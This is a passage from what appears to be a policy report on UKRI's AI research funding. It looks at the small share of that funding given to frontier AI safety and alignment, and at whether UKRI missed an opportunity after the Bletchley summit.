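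Under "responsible and trustworthy AI", UKRI's delivery plan for 2026 to 2027 lists training for small and medium-sized businesses, which BRAID will lead, and work on international standards for "safer, greener AI". The plan's summary of the AI strategy does not mention alignment.

The first major investment under the strategy was in two laboratories, led by Foerster and David Barber, head of the generative models hub. UKRI had planned to spend £40 million on one laboratory, then decided to fund two for up to £60 million. Barber's laboratory works on open-source AI. Foerster's will look for ways to train AI without enormous data centres, and he wants the results to be "better aligned with human needs". Some of this work may apply to frontier safety, but the stated aims are openness, efficiency and usefulness. Each laboratory gets about £8 million at first, and the rest depends on an assessment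 in autumn 2026.

UKRI wrote these plans more than two years after Bletchley, which weakens the timing explanation. The plans fit better with a deliberate choice to focus on growth and adoption and leave most frontier safety to AISI and ARIA. If UKRI spent the same strict share of the £1.6 billion on direct work as in the earlier programmes, the total would be about £940,000 over four years. A 1% share would be £16 million, slightly more than the Alignment Project had when it started.

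### Whether UKRI missed an opportunity

The harshest judgement of UKRI is that it had a clear warning, and the money and researchers to act on it, but did not. Quinn's worry about the pace of safety funding and AISI's reference to a gap support the view that the field needed more money, though neither directly criticises UKRI. The case against TAS is weak, because few people in government were worried about general-purpose models in 2020, but the case against the keystones is stronger. One keystone grant for frontier safety would have raised the strict share from 0.06% to about 2.2%.

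The budget paid for three projects, so to fund that grant the consortium would have had to give up AdSoLve, PHAWM or PROBabLE Futures, or ask UKRI for more money. It is also uncertain whether a good team would have applied. The Alignment Project later drew a strong response, but it was open to applicants worldwide, and most of the systemic safety grants went to work close to ordinary responsible AI research.

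Some British researchers were suitable, however, including the two teams whose safety-related bids for mathematics hubs had failed. EPSRC could have invited teams like these to compete for a small, separate fund after the summit, with safety as a criterion. A fund of £5 million would have been 3% of the base and would have shown whether universities had enough good ideas to justify a larger one.

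The criticism applies more strongly to 2026 than to 2023. By the time UKRI added £20 million to its plans for new AI laboratories, the response to the Alignment Project had shown that a shortage of interested researchers was no longer a convincing reason to leave out frontier safety.
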